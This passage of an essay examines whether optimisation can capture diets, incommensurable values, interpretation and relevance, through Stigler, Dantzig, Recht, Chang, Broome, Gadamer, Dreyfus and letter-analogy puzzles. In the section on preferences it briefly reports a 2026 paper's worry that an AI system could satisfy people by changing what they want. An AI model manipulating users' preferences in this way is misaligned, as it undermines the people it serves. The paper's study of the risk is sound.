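*The Diet Problem Revisited* (Smith, 1961) gives a version with two foods that can be solved by hand, although it minimises calories instead of price. A cup of beef broth has 4 grams of protein, no vitamin B1 and 30 calories. Ten pecans have 3 grams of protein, 0.1 milligrams of vitamin B1 and 229 calories. The daily diet must supply 70 grams of protein and 1 milligram of the vitamin. Only pecans contain the vitamin, so the diet needs 100 of them, which also provide 30 grams of protein. Ten cups of broth supply the other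 40 grams with fewer calories than extra pecans would. The optimal diet is therefore ten cups of broth and 100 pecans, at 2,590 calories.

Stigler had no exact method for the full problem, but he found a diet that cost $39.93 a year at 1939 prices. *The "Stigler Gap"* (Locks, 1980) lists the quantities: 370 pounds of wheat flour, 285 pounds of dried navy beans, 111 pounds of cabbage, 23 pounds of spinach and 57 cans of evaporated milk. This works out to about a pound of flour and three-quarters of a pound of beans a day. In 1947 nine clerks with desk calculators spent about 120 person-days finding the optimal diet with George Dantzig's new simplex method. Dantzig (1990) recalls in *The Diet Problem* that it cost $39.69. It contained beef liver instead of the evaporated milk that Recht mentions.

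The monotony comes from the mathematics as well as the prices. If a problem of this type has a cheapest solution, it has one that uses no more foods than there are constraints. Nine nutrient requirements can therefore be met at the lowest cost with nine foods or fewer, even if the shop sells thousands.

Stigler wanted to know how little adequate nutrition could cost. Flour and beans are a sensible answer to that question, though they would be an absurd answer to the question of what to eat. Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) quotes his remark that "no one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone". Professional dietitians' low-cost diets were two or three times as expensive because they allowed for taste, variety and the prestige of certain foods.

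In the early 1950s, Dantzig used a computer to plan his own diet after his doctor told him to lose weight. He limited himself to 1,500 calories a day and maximised the weight of his food minus its water, which he hoped would measure how full he felt. From more than 500 foods, the computer selected a plausible menu plus 500 gallons of vinegar, because his data listed vinegar as containing no water. He removed vinegar, and the next menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. He tried four in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. His doctor explained that the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt because most people had enough sense not to eat too much. When Dantzig limited himself to three cubes, the menu included two pounds of bran, and when he limited the bran, it included two pounds of molasses. His wife Anne then used some ideas from the menus to plan a diet for him herself, and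 he lost 22 pounds.

The episode has two of Rittel and Webber's properties on a small scale. Dantzig discovered most of his requirements only when he saw a solution that broke them, and the process stopped when Anne got tired of it. But he had added only a few constraints when they gave up, so this doesn't show that a good formulation was impossible.

Locks looked for the cheapest diet that could be made from 392 foods sold in supermarkets in Stillwater, Oklahoma. He set minimums for 11 nutrients and maximums for nearly all of them. The cheapest diet cost $15.55 a month and contained 20 foods, including both white and brown sugar at every meal. He then set a minimum gap between servings of each food, so that a food with a gap of eight meals could appear at most ten times in a month of 90 meals. Twelve further rules required at least 60 servings of meat, poultry or fish, allowed no more than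 four candy bars, and added tartar sauce to every serving of fish. The new diet cost $34.51 and contained 68 foods. Two nutrition consultants thought it relatively good, but they had also advised on the nutritional limits, so they were not independent.

This is good evidence against an expressibility limit for diets, since the extra rules turned a ridiculous answer into a reasonable one. But in the final diet, 56 of the 68 foods were at the maximum Locks had allowed. Locks's judgement in setting those limits had therefore decided most of the menu, and the computer filled them as cheaply as possible.

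### Recht's boundary and its reviewers

Jeremy Kun, a mathematical writer who works on compilers, summarises Recht's conditions for using optimisation. The measure of success must be unambiguous, measurable and stable over time. The people concerned must agree that a mathematical solution is good enough in practice, and the problem must be expressible as an optimisation. Microchip design meets these conditions because engineers build chips from standard parts and control the environment inside them. Recht thinks societies don't meet them, because people are too unpredictable and disagree about what to aim for.

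Recht also has an explanation for why computers seem to beat people whenever anyone compares them. A fair comparison needs a clear outcome and good data, and engineers can build a machine to do well at a task that has both. In a passage that Farrell quotes, Recht writes that if we can measure why people might outperform machines, "then we can build machines to outperform people". So a long list of victories on tests may be weak evidence of how machines perform on tasks that are hard to test. This warning is reasonable, but it doesn't establish that machines do badly on those tasks.

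Farrell agrees with most of the book, but he thinks Recht has no reliable way to tell in advance which problems suit machine learning, and that the only real test is to build a system that works. Recht says, for example, that nobody knows how to turn "good driver" into a clean statistical outcome, yet Farrell notes that engineers have made self-driving cars plausible in far more places than before. If the range of suitable problems grows whenever engineers find a new way to pose one, its current limits can't support a firm prediction about general AI.

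A clear objective is not enough to make optimisation practical, as Kun's own work on compilers shows. A compiler translates a program into instructions a computer can run, and its goals, such as speed, correctness and low memory use, are clear and measurable. But searching for the best translation of a whole program would take too long, so compilers improve it in separate passes, mostly by rules of thumb. Kun also complains that computing is "a sideshow" in the book. The failures Recht describes are mostly in medical regulation and economic policy, and could have happened without computers. He also doesn't explain which other ways of knowing he wants people to respect. For these reasons, the book is stronger evidence about bad policy than about the limits of deep learning.

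Cho is more sympathetic, and adds that people wrongly apply a result that is best on average to every individual. Dan Davies is sympathetic too, but in Back of Mind's *everything is a nail, or at least it ought to be* he defends reshaping problems to suit a powerful tool, arguing that someone who has just invented the hammer should look for things to nail together. The drawback, in his view, is that the important work becomes deciding what to measure. After that, the optimiser's choice will always look best on the evidence, because any other choice scores worse on that measure by definition.

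### Roitblat's "anthropogenic debt"

Roitblat applies this point to AI, citing the computer scientist Pedro Domingos's formula that learning consists of representation, evaluation and optimisation. He argues that people supply the first two and the machine only adjusts parameters. He calls the human contribution "anthropogenic debt", and compares the machine to a runner who drives almost to the end of a marathon and walks across the line. By this argument, a generally intelligent system would have to create its own representations and evaluations.

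One of Roitblat's examples is a set of puzzles by the computer scientist Mikhail Bongard. Each shows six drawings that share a feature and six that lack it, and the solver must say what the feature is. It could be almost any visual relation. In 2018 Sergii Kharagorgiev simplified the task so that a network saw five drawings from each group and chose which of two further drawings belonged with the first group. He first trained the network on a million images made from 24 kinds of shape, and it did reasonably well on the simplified task. Roitblat gives Kharagorgiev most of the credit for turning an open-ended puzzle into a classification problem.

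Roitblat makes a similar argument about insight. Suppose someone removes two opposite corners from a chessboard and asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. Trying arrangements one by one could take a very long time. But each domino covers one black and one white square. The missing corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so no arrangement works. He says that a solver reaches such an answer by finding a useful way to represent the problem, and that nobody knows how to get there by gradually improving a score. Similarly, Einstein had to rethink mass and energy to write E = mc², even though a school pupil can use the equation.

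The argument is strongest for systems like Kharagorgiev's, where a person reframed the task that the machine then solved. It is less clear for language models, whose developers chose the network, the training text and the objective but did not frame each task that users bring. Roitblat replies that people have cast all these tasks as a single task of paraphrasing the training text, and that a model fails where there is no suitable pattern to paraphrase. That is a claim about what training produces, and the fact that people designed the training is not enough to establish it.

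### Formulating a problem or inheriting it

Suppose a head teacher asks a language model what to do about falling attendance. The model suggests separating long illnesses from odd days off, comparing pupils on different bus routes, and checking whether the fall began when the timetable changed. It then proposes a target for each cause, which turns a vague request into several problems with measurable goals.

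The model probably learned much of this from its training text, which likely includes many reports on school attendance. The prompt also helped by stating that attendance was the problem. Roitblat would say that the model inherited its formulation. He accepts that a model trained on every paper about tiling could probably pick out the colouring argument for the chessboard, but he doesn't count that as general intelligence.

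However, whether a formulation is borrowed can't be the whole test, because Simon's architect also takes requirements from memory, handbooks and specialists. An experienced school inspector would produce much the same list as the model, for much the same reason. Disqualifying the model for borrowing a formulation would also disqualify most professional work.

A more useful test is whether the model can tell when a familiar formulation doesn't fit. Suppose the school's recorded attendance fell in the week the office began counting late arrivals as absences. A good adviser would notice that actual attendance may not have fallen, and would drop the plan for bus routes. An experimenter could hide many such facts in otherwise ordinary cases, then give the model the records and ask only what is wrong, so that the prompt contains no hints. A model that kept noticing these facts would be doing more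 than repeating a standard plan. Simon warned that any solver tends to fit new information to the formulations it already has, which is a reason to expect failures from people as well as models.

Inventing a formulation that nobody has used before is a higher standard. Roitblat's strict definition of general intelligence requires it because some people have done it. His looser definition, based on paid work, does not, since most people never do. The standard is also hard to test on his terms. He argues that success on a task never reveals how the system succeeded, so he could attribute any apparent insight to an undiscovered pattern in the training text. Testing a model on problems that people first solved after its training ended would reduce that doubt, though the text might already have contained related ideas. His statement that computers are "very poor" at creating novel equations is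 easier to check. It describes performance as of February 2025, and newer systems can make it outdated. Researchers can also measure how well models choose experiments or design evaluations, and some have built search methods that generate their own problems.

Even a model that was good at all this might leave the head teacher with a choice between two formulations of her problem. One might aim for the highest average attendance, and the other might put the few pupils who are hardly ever in school first. The records could show what each would cost and which pupils it would help. But to rank the two, somebody would have to decide how much the attendance of those few pupils matters compared with everyone else's.

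## Values that cannot be ranked on a single scale

The head teacher may be unable to rank her two plans even after she has used the records to settle every factual question. Neither seems better to her, and it would be odd to call them exactly equal. Philosophers call two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Such pairs would violate Completeness, the von Neumann-Morgenstern axiom that requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them.

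Isaiah Berlin argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. *The Specification Trap* (2025) concludes that, if he was right, AI developers have no correct weights to find, and a weighted sum suppresses the conflict between the values. But different kinds of value don't always produce hard choices. Kangyu Wang points out in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) that apples and oranges differ in kind, yet a shopper may know exactly how many of one she would swap for the other. An argument against single objectives therefore has to identify particular options that nobody can rank.

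### Two careers and a pay rise

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out. Someone could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Call the legal career L and the musical career C, and let L+ be the same legal career with an extra £1,000 a year. She might reasonably judge that:

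1. Neither L nor C is better than the other.
2. L+ is better than L.
3. L+ is not better than C.

Suppose a function u gives each career a number, and one career has a higher number than another exactly when it is better. Judgement 1 rules out both u(L) > u(C) and u(C) > u(L), so u(L) = u(C). Judgement 2 requires u(L+) > u(L). So u(L+) > u(C), which means L+ is better than C and contradicts judgement 3.

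For example, if law and music both score 70, law with higher pay must score more than 70, so it beats music. Lowering law to 69 would leave room for the pay rise, but then music would have been better than law before the rise. Changing the scale doesn't help, because the proof uses only the order of the numbers. An optimiser that relied on u would choose her career on the basis of £1,000 a year.

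*Hard Choices* (Chang, 2017) uses desserts to illustrate what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls the small-improvement argument. You taste a lemon sorbet and an apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. Whipped cream improves the pie, but you may still not prefer the improved pie to the sorbet.

### Options on a par

Many philosophers have concluded that such options are incomparable. Chang thinks they are comparable, and that "better", "worse" and "equally good" leave out a fourth possibility, which she calls being "on a par". She compares Mozart with Michelangelo for creativity. Neither seems more creative, and their work is too different for them to be exactly equal. She then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, from Michelangelo down to one who is plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor, and Chang doubts that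 one small step up the series could make two artists incomparable. She concludes that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too. Critics reject her assumption about small steps, which resembles the reasoning that adding one grain of sand never turns a few grains into a heap.

The proof about u doesn't depend on whether Chang is right about parity, because u fails for any pair that fits the three judgements. But whether she is right does affect what a machine should do next. Chang argues in *Human in the Loop!* that machines that choose for people should recognise hard choices and ask a human to make them. She thinks flipping a coin would be permissible if two options were incomparable, but if they are on a par, people can do better by committing themselves to one option, which gives them a new reason to choose it. In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), she says that machines cannot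 do this for us. She compares an AI that ranks everything to well-meaning parents who pick their child's career and spouse. Each choice may be reasonable, but the child ends up as the person the parents wanted.

Wang agrees that a coin flip would be wrong for some hard choices. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother, and tossing a coin seems a poor way to decide. But Wang thinks a coin flip is fine for choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona. He also objects that Chang says little about particular AI technologies, and that handing over every hard choice is impractical in a moving car.

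Chang told Cherwell that AI models have the wrong fundamental structure, but her own research project suggests that smaller changes might be enough. According to *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, the project uses toy models and includes work on a recruitment system that refers hard choices to the hiring committee. As part of its work on language models, her team is also prototyping an app that tells users whether they face a hard choice and asks what they are willing to commit to. If a standard language model can do this reliably, training on a single number does not prevent a system from recognising parity.

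### Vagueness and ignorance

The philosopher John Broome thinks these comparisons are vague. "Better career" would then be like "bald", which has borderline cases that counting hairs cannot settle. On this view, it is neither true nor false that law is better than music, so judgement 1 is not true and the small-improvement argument fails at its first step.

Broome's main argument concerns the edge of the supposed zone of incommensurability. A £1,000 rise doesn't make law better than music and a £1 million rise surely does, but for some rises in between it is unclear whether law is better. In these unclear cases it is false that music is better, but not false that law is. Broome's "collapsing principle" holds that in any such case law is better. The unclear cases would then be clear, so the zone would need a sharp edge, which is hard to believe. He concludes that there is no such zone and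 that the whole range is vague. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports many counterexamples to the principle, and Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Incommensurability and Vagueness* offers a formal model in which vagueness and incommensurability coexist.

If Broome is right, an optimiser can use any reasonable precise definition of "better", and no fact about the careers will show that it chose wrongly. Chang objects that hard choices would then be easy, since we could settle them arbitrarily. But people also agonise over where to set a vague boundary, such as the age of criminal responsibility, which weakens the objection.

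Others think there is a true ranking but we don't know it. If they are right, an objective exists and the difficulty is a specification limit. Chang uses her dessert example to answer this view, since you are the authority on what tastes better to you. If the cream makes too small a difference to notice, she suggests adding more. A defender of the ignorance view can reply that people sometimes misjudge even their own pleasures. Wang answers with Sartre's student, who would still be torn if he knew exactly how much he could contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer. Most philosophers in the field share that intuition, but it doesn't prove the ignorance view wrong.

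### Several utility functions instead of one

Economists can represent incomplete preferences without settling this dispute. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, replace the single utility function with a set of them. One option is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected value. They prove that such a set exists if preferences satisfy the other standard axioms and a technical condition holds, as it does for any finite list of outcomes.

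Suppose the person choosing a career cares about pay and fulfilment, and thinks it reasonable to give pay a weight of either 0.6 or 0.4. This gives two functions:

u₁ = 0.6 × pay + 0.4 × fulfilment

u₂ = 0.4 × pay + 0.6 × fulfilment

| Career | Pay | Fulfilment | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 8 | 3 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Better-paid law | 8.5 | 3 | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| Music | 3 | 8 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Debt collection | 9 | 0 | 5.4 | 3.6 |

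Better-paid law scores higher than law on both functions, and law scores higher than debt collection on both. But better-paid law scores higher than music on u₁ and lower on u₂, so neither ranks above the other. All three of the original judgements therefore hold. A large enough pay rise would still put law above music, since law scores higher on both functions once its pay score exceeds 10.5.

The method eliminates two careers but does not decide between the other two, law and music. Averaging the functions would settle that choice, but it would bring back the original problem. They would tie at 5.5, and the small rise would then put law ahead at 5.75.

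The economist Amartya Sen has a distinction that fits this result. An optimal option is at least as good as every other, while a maximal option is one that no other option beats. Gray, in *Optimization and Maximization*, writes the maximal options in a set S as

M(S, ≻) = {x ∈ S | for all y ∈ S: y ⊁ x}

Here better-paid law and music are both maximal, but neither is optimal. Sen argues in *Reason and Justice* that reasoning can properly end with a maximal option. Someone who turned down both careers because neither was best could easily end up with something worse than either.

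Wang describes a similar approach to liver transplants, in which Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of rules for how far a donated liver should travel. Sharing livers more widely gives sicker patients a fairer chance, but longer journeys carry medical risks. The researchers identified the rules that no other rule beat on every measure and left the choice among them to policymakers.

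This method, called Pareto optimisation, uses no weights, so it rules out fewer options than a set of utility functions does. It would keep debt collection because that job has the highest pay. Wang adds that the method cannot distinguish a hard choice from a tie, or even from an easy choice between options that are good in different ways.

### Preferences as a target for AI

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises the common assumption that an AI system should maximise the satisfaction of human preferences. One of its objections is that using a utility function means assuming people can always trade their values off against each other. The paper gives the example of someone choosing between a democracy where she risks severe poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom. It also cites experiments in which people's preferences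 were incomplete.

A traditional defence of Completeness is that people with incomplete preferences can be exploited. Someone with the better-paid legal career might swap it for music, since she doesn't prefer either, and then for the same reason swap music for the original legal career, which pays £1,000 a year less. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply, following the philosopher Elliott Thornley, that she can avoid this loss by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down, so she would refuse the second swap. She can follow this rule without a complete ranking, though she has to remember past offers.

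Suggested alternatives to a single number include lists of numbers and ranges. Ranges work for the three careers if "better" means that one range lies wholly above another. For example, law could be 4 to 5, better-paid law 6 to 7, and music 3 to 8. But ranges fail if a small pay rise also improves music, and the improved music career is still not better than law. The range for improved music would have to start above the top of music's range but no higher than the top of law's, so the top of music's range would be below the top of law's. The range for better-paid law starts above the top of law's, so better-paid law would be better than music, which contradicts judgement 3. The two utility functions in the table can handle improvements to both careers.

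Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept single-number rewards for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to make trade-offs. For general assistants, they propose that the people affected negotiate standards suited to the system's role. Wang replies that such standards can also conflict and produce hard choices. He expects preference data to remain important because it is plentiful and doesn't depend on a small group of experts.

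More recent work extends the criticism. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) points out that newer training methods do not use a separate reward model but still rely on preference data. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly by interacting with AI, so a system could satisfy people by changing what they want. This problem is different from incommensurability, and a set of utility functions would not solve it if the system could influence every function in the set.

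### One scale or several

Scoring careers with a single number can still lead to an acceptable choice. With any weight on pay between 0.4 and 0.6, either better-paid law or music comes out on top, and nothing on the list beats either of them. But the scoring misrepresents the choice by turning an open question into a ranking. This may do little harm to one person, but a careers service that used a weight of 0.5 for everyone with these preferences would send them all into law, although none of them thought law was better.

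Wang suggests a way to avoid this, though he has not tested it. An AI agent would contain several reward models with slightly different weights, and would treat a choice as hard whenever they disagreed. Each model would still be an ordinary optimiser. He thinks resolving a hard choice is a further problem, because people can deliberate and change their priorities, while no known AI system can revise its own objectives as freely. He is unsure whether an AI system should be able to, since it might also adopt dangerous goals. An AI adviser can often leave the decision to the person whose life it affects.

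A language model's objective also ranks replies, not the options they discuss. Someone who asks which career to choose might be told "law", "music", or why neither is better and what she would give up by choosing each. A reward model could score that explanation highest even if the careers themselves have no ranking. Developers would need judges who can tell a hard choice from a tie or from simple uncertainty. Wang doubts that enough people can do this reliably, and a shortage of such judges would be a specification limit. Some replies, such as a blunt one and a kind one, may also be impossible to rank on a single scale, in which case the objective would face the same difficulty with the replies themselves.

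If incommensurable options exist, they set an expressibility limit on optimisation with one scale, but not on optimisation with several. With several scales, a computer can find the options that no other option beats, and people facing the same choice can't find a better one. But the method needs a list of options and a set of reasonable ways to score them. Pay and fulfilment are a plausible start for careers, but it is much less clear what the scores would measure for interpretations of a poem.

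## Questions about meaning

Critics of optimisation often cite questions about meaning as problems with no objective, but "meaning" covers at least three questions. Someone may want to know what a word or sentence means, how to interpret a text or an event, or what makes a life meaningful. A score for the answers would have to measure something different in each case.

### What a score would have to measure

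For words and sentences, *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) defines meaning precisely enough to score understanding. It treats meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, or what a speaker uses the expression to get across. Understanding e means working out i, so a score could be how often a listener gets the speaker's intent right. The intent can be hard to work out, as when a photographer in one of the paper's examples asks someone to "do a Napoleon" and wants a hand inside the coat flap. But the photographer knows what she wanted and can say whether she got it.

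Interpretation is harder to score because it is often unclear which facts count. *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (Fjelland, 2020) retells an example from Theodore Roszak, in which a skilled psychiatrist sees many patients with nightmares, suicidal thoughts and a terror of being watched by people who will hurt them. They all get worse despite his efforts. They seem to be ill and the treatment seems to be failing, until Roszak reveals that the office is in Buchenwald and the patients are prisoners in the concentration camp. A score based only on how well an interpretation explained what happened in the consulting room would leave out this decisive fact. With a poem there may be no such fact to discover, and two readings may each explain lines that the other cannot.

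People disagree about what a numerical score for a meaningful life should measure. The philosopher Richard Taylor imagined that the gods gave Sisyphus, who must roll a stone up a hill for ever, a powerful desire to roll stones. Sisyphus would score very well on a survey of life satisfaction. Taylor thought that meaning comes from within, so the survey would measure roughly the right thing. The philosopher Susan Wolf thinks a meaningful life also needs projects that are worth caring about, which would require a separate measure of worth. More data about Sisyphus could not settle this disagreement. Someone who asks a language model about the meaning of life still wants a useful reply, and replies can be good or bad even if nobody can measure how meaningful her life is.

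### A puzzle with several good answers

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter began inventing letter puzzles around 1980 to study interpretation on a very small scale. In one, abc changes to abd, and the solver must work out what xyz changes to.

The natural idea is to replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, but nothing comes after z. Many people answer xya, as if the alphabet were a circle. Mitchell and Hofstadter, in *The Role of Computational Temperature in a Computer Model of Concepts*, rule this out on purpose, so that the solver has to look at the strings again. Several answers remain:

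| Answer | Rule applied to xyz | Relation to the change from abc to abd |
|---|---|---|
| xyd | Replace the last letter with d | Describes the original change literally |
| xyz | Replace every c with d | Also literal, but there is no c to replace |
| yyz | Replace the first letter with the next in the alphabet | Swaps "last" for "first" |
| wyz | Replace the first letter with the one before it in the alphabet | Swaps "last" for "first" and "next" for "before" |

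Mitchell and Hofstadter prefer wyz. The string abc starts the alphabet and xyz ends it, so each is a kind of mirror image of the other. If a corresponds to z, then c corresponds to x, and moving c forwards corresponds to moving x backwards. The answer yyz makes only half of this reversal, because it changes x but moves it forwards.

Their program Copycat solved such puzzles by building up a description of the strings. It kept a number called the temperature, which started at 100 and fell as the parts of the description fitted together better. The program chose more randomly at higher temperatures. In one run it matched a with x, b with y and c with z, and the temperature fell almost to zero. Then it tried to find the letter after z and failed. The temperature jumped back to 100, and the program broke up its earlier matches and eventually matched a with z. It then reorganised the rest of the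 description around that match and answered wyz. Most runs didn't get this far, and Copycat more often answered xyd, xyz or yyz.

The temperature is close to an objective for interpretation, because it scores a way of seeing the strings without a list of correct answers. But a description can fit together well and still be useless, since the temperature was almost zero for one that could not produce any answer.

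### Scoring answers and scoring reasons

The simplest way to mark the puzzle is with an answer key, but somebody has to write it. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, note that these puzzles have no single correct answer, although people usually agree. They used a key from earlier work by Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu, who had relied on their own intuitions about which answers showed abstract reasoning. *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) instead counts the answer people tend to prefer as correct. If abc becomes abd, it marks pqrt as correct for pqrs, while accepting that pqrd is another possible solution. Both methods would probably give the same key for pqrs, but they could easily give different keys for xyz, where the most insightful answer may not be the most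 popular.

The alternative is to ask people for their reasons and score these together with their answers. Suppose Ann answers wyz because "w sounded right", and Ben answers xyd because "the last letter becomes d". If the answer key lists wyz, Ann scores 1 and Ben scores 0, but a judge who read their reasons would probably rank Ben higher.

Some of this judging is mechanical. A program can check that Ben's rule turns abc into abd and xyz into xyd. But the rule behind wyz fails the same check, because it cannot turn abc into abd. That answer is defensible only if swapping "last" for "first" and "next" for "before" still counts as making the same change. A judge has to settle the interpretive question of which swaps are fair before giving a score.

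The merit of an answer also depends on the puzzle, as two examples in Indiana University Bloomington's *Letter Analogy Problems* show. If efg changes to efw, ghi could become whi, by replacing g with w, or ghw, by replacing the last letter with w. If efg changes to wfg instead, the same two answers are possible for different reasons. Replacing the first letter with w gives whi. For ghw, efg is read as running backwards through the alphabet from g and ghi as running forwards from g, and the letter farthest from g is replaced with w.

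Copycat's successor, Metacat, could do some of this judging. Marshall writes in *Metacat Home Page* that a user can give the program an answer and it will work backwards to find a reason for it. It can also compare two answers and summarise in English how they differ. Metacat relied on a limited set of concepts about letters, and there is no such set for open questions about poems or schools.

Scoring people's reasons is a richer proxy than checking their answers against a key, but it has its own problems. People can make up a reason after they have answered, and a persuasive reason can score higher than a good one.

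The puzzle does not establish a limit on what an objective can express. Anyone who can rank the 17,576 possible three-letter answers has an objective. If nobody can rank wyz against xyd, several scales can represent the missing ranking, as they did for law and music. The puzzle is better evidence that an answer key can be a poor objective for a question people can discuss sensibly.

Most tests of language models have used answer keys. In 2023 Webb and his colleagues reported that GPT-3 did better than the average student on most types of letter puzzle. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet or replaced the letters with symbols. On the simplest puzzles, people got 75% right across all the alphabets, while GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got between 35% and 49%.

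Those results are now out of date. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, tested five newer models on 1,200 puzzles in a scrambled alphabet. GPT-5.4 got 99.17% right when the strings used neighbouring letters and 97.33% when the letters were two places apart. On the harter version, the weakest model, GLM-5.3, scored 29.5%, and people in an earlier study scored 51.5%. The scores count only exact matches with an answer key, so they don't measure whether GPT-5.4 could explain why someone might prefer wyz to xyd.

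### Standards that change during reading

The philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer described in *Truth and Method* (1960) how readers revise their expectations as they read. He was not writing about computers, but his account supplies the first two premises of an argument against treating interpretation as optimisation:

1. A reader starts with expectations about what a text is and what would count as making sense of it.
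2. The text upsets some of those expectations, and the reader changes her standards along with her interpretation.
3. An optimiser needs to have its objective before it starts.
4. So interpretation is not optimisation.

In *A Modest Proposal* (1729), for example, Jonathan Swift recommends that poor Irish families sell their babies as food and supports the plan with calculations. A reader who takes him at his word will judge whether the plan is decent and the sums are right. Once she realises that the essay is satire, she will ask what Swift is attacking and how well he does it. She could not have started with that standard, because she learned from the essay that she needed it. Gadamer also thought that readers in each period bring new expectations to a text, so no interpretation is final.

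The weak point is the step to (4). Training a model requires an objective in advance, but that objective doesn't have to be the standard the model applies when it reads Swift. Suppose the training text includes a student's essay: "At first I checked his sums. Then I saw that this was not a plan at all but a". The next word is "satire". A model that tracks the student's change of mind might give that word a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. A model that still predicts a discussion of economics might give it 0.05, for a loss of 3.00. Training therefore favours the model that follows the change in standards, even though nobody has written those standards down.

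The most important reply to the claim that meaning has no objective to optimise is that a model can train on the practice of interpretation without anyone defining meaning first. Human writing is full of interpretation, including book reviews, court judgments, sermons and quarrels about what somebody meant by a text message, and a model trains on all of this when it learns to predict that writing.

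However, a model trained in this way also learns to continue a confident misreading of Swift, so developers need another way to tell good interpretations from likely ones.

Someone who accepts Gadamer's account can keep the first three premises but must either reject the inference to (4) or argue that a model with a fixed training objective cannot change its standards partway through a text. A defender of optimisation must give up the idea that one ranking of interpretations of Swift holds for all readers at all times, and must specify whose standards any ranking uses and when.

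### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus doubted that a computer could acquire a human practice. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) he argued that much human knowledge is tacit, meaning that people have it but cannot state it, and therefore cannot program it into a computer. Fjelland illustrates tacit knowledge with an example from Michael Polanyi. A cyclist stays upright by steering along a series of small curves, and for a given angle of imbalance the curvature is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclists know this, and knowing it would not make them ride better.

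Fjelland accepts that deep learning has overturned the second premise. Expert Go players sometimes say only that a position has "good shape", and AlphaGo, a Go program built with deep learning, beat one of the best of them in 2016. He therefore relies on another of Dreyfus's arguments:

1. To understand people, one has to share their world by having a body, growing up in a culture and acting among other people.
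2. Computers do none of this.
3. So computers will never acquire human-like intelligence.

Fjelland thinks causation is the clearest example of this. During a cholera epidemic in London around 1850, the physician John Snow found 315 deaths per 10,000 households among customers of one water company and 37 among customers of another. The figures alone did not prove that the water was responsible. Snow sealed a pump he suspected, and the epidemic ended. Fjelland concludes that finding causes requires intervening in the world, and that computers cannot intervene.

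However, Fjelland's readers learn about the pump without touching it. Text contains reports of many interventions, and a model can learn from those reports as people do. Language models can also now intervene in a small part of the world by running a program, changing a line and seeing what happens.

Fjelland tested machine understanding by asking a chatbot called Mitsuku whose hand he would be holding if he shook its hand. It replied that the question was dumb but couldn't explain why. The test is dated, and because Mitsuku worked mainly from hand-written patterns, its failure is poor evidence about deep learning.

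The Buchenwald example also gives Fjelland less support than it first appears to. One sentence can convey the fact that makes the patients' behaviour intelligible, and most people know about concentration camps from books and films. Fjelland says that few of us can fully understand such prisoners, but that we can understand them to some degree. If reading can increase that understanding, his first premise is too strong. He could keep a weaker version, in which some understanding requires experience, but he would then have to identify the intellectual tasks that depend on that understanding.

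His opponents have to concede that text does not contain everything people know. Nobody learns to balance on a bicycle from a book, for example. But this gap in the training data would not show that the missing skills have no objective to optimise. A robot could learn to balance by optimisation, with a penalty for falling over.

### Deciding what is relevant

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, make a more general argument about how living things pick out what matters to them. A paramecium and a porpoise both live in water. To the tiny paramecium water is like syrup and it has to drill its way through, while the porpoise hardly notices the stickiness and needs a streamlined shape. The same surroundings present them with different problems. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

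1. In an open-ended world, there is no definite list of features that might be relevant to an action, and the relevant ones have no property in common.
2. Optimisation needs a defined set of possibilities to search.
3. Choosing that set by optimisation would need another set to search, and so on for ever.
4. Living things nevertheless manage to pick out what is relevant.
5. So they must be doing something that no algorithm can fully capture.

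Jaeger and colleagues trace this ability to an organism's need to keep itself alive. They argue that nothing can be relevant to a system if nothing is good or bad for it.

The third premise is the most doubtful. The regress ends if something other than another search fixes the outermost set of possibilities. Evolution did this for animals by giving them particular senses and drives. For a language model, engineers choose the vocabulary and the structure of the network, and training adjusts how strongly each part of a passage affects the next word. Suppose a detective story mentions muddy boots, wallpaper and hundreds of other details, and ends with "the murderer was". To predict the name, a model has to give weight to the boots and ignore the wallpaper, though no engineer has specified that boots are relevant. A network can also learn to recognise cats without a definition of a cat, so the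 lack of a common property is not an obstacle.

Jaeger and colleagues would answer that the model still works inside a "small world" that people defined for it, even when its training leaves the targets open. This is true, but a language model's small world includes any situation that somebody can describe in writing. Jaeger and colleagues also accept that algorithms can imitate the process superficially, and claim only that algorithms will never capture all of it. The missing part matters for general AI only if it makes a difference to some intellectual task.

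A review also titled *Naturalizing relevance realization* objects that the argument relies on classical notions of computation and leaves out unconventional ways of processing information. Even if that is right, the objection does little to defend deep learning, which runs on conventional computers.

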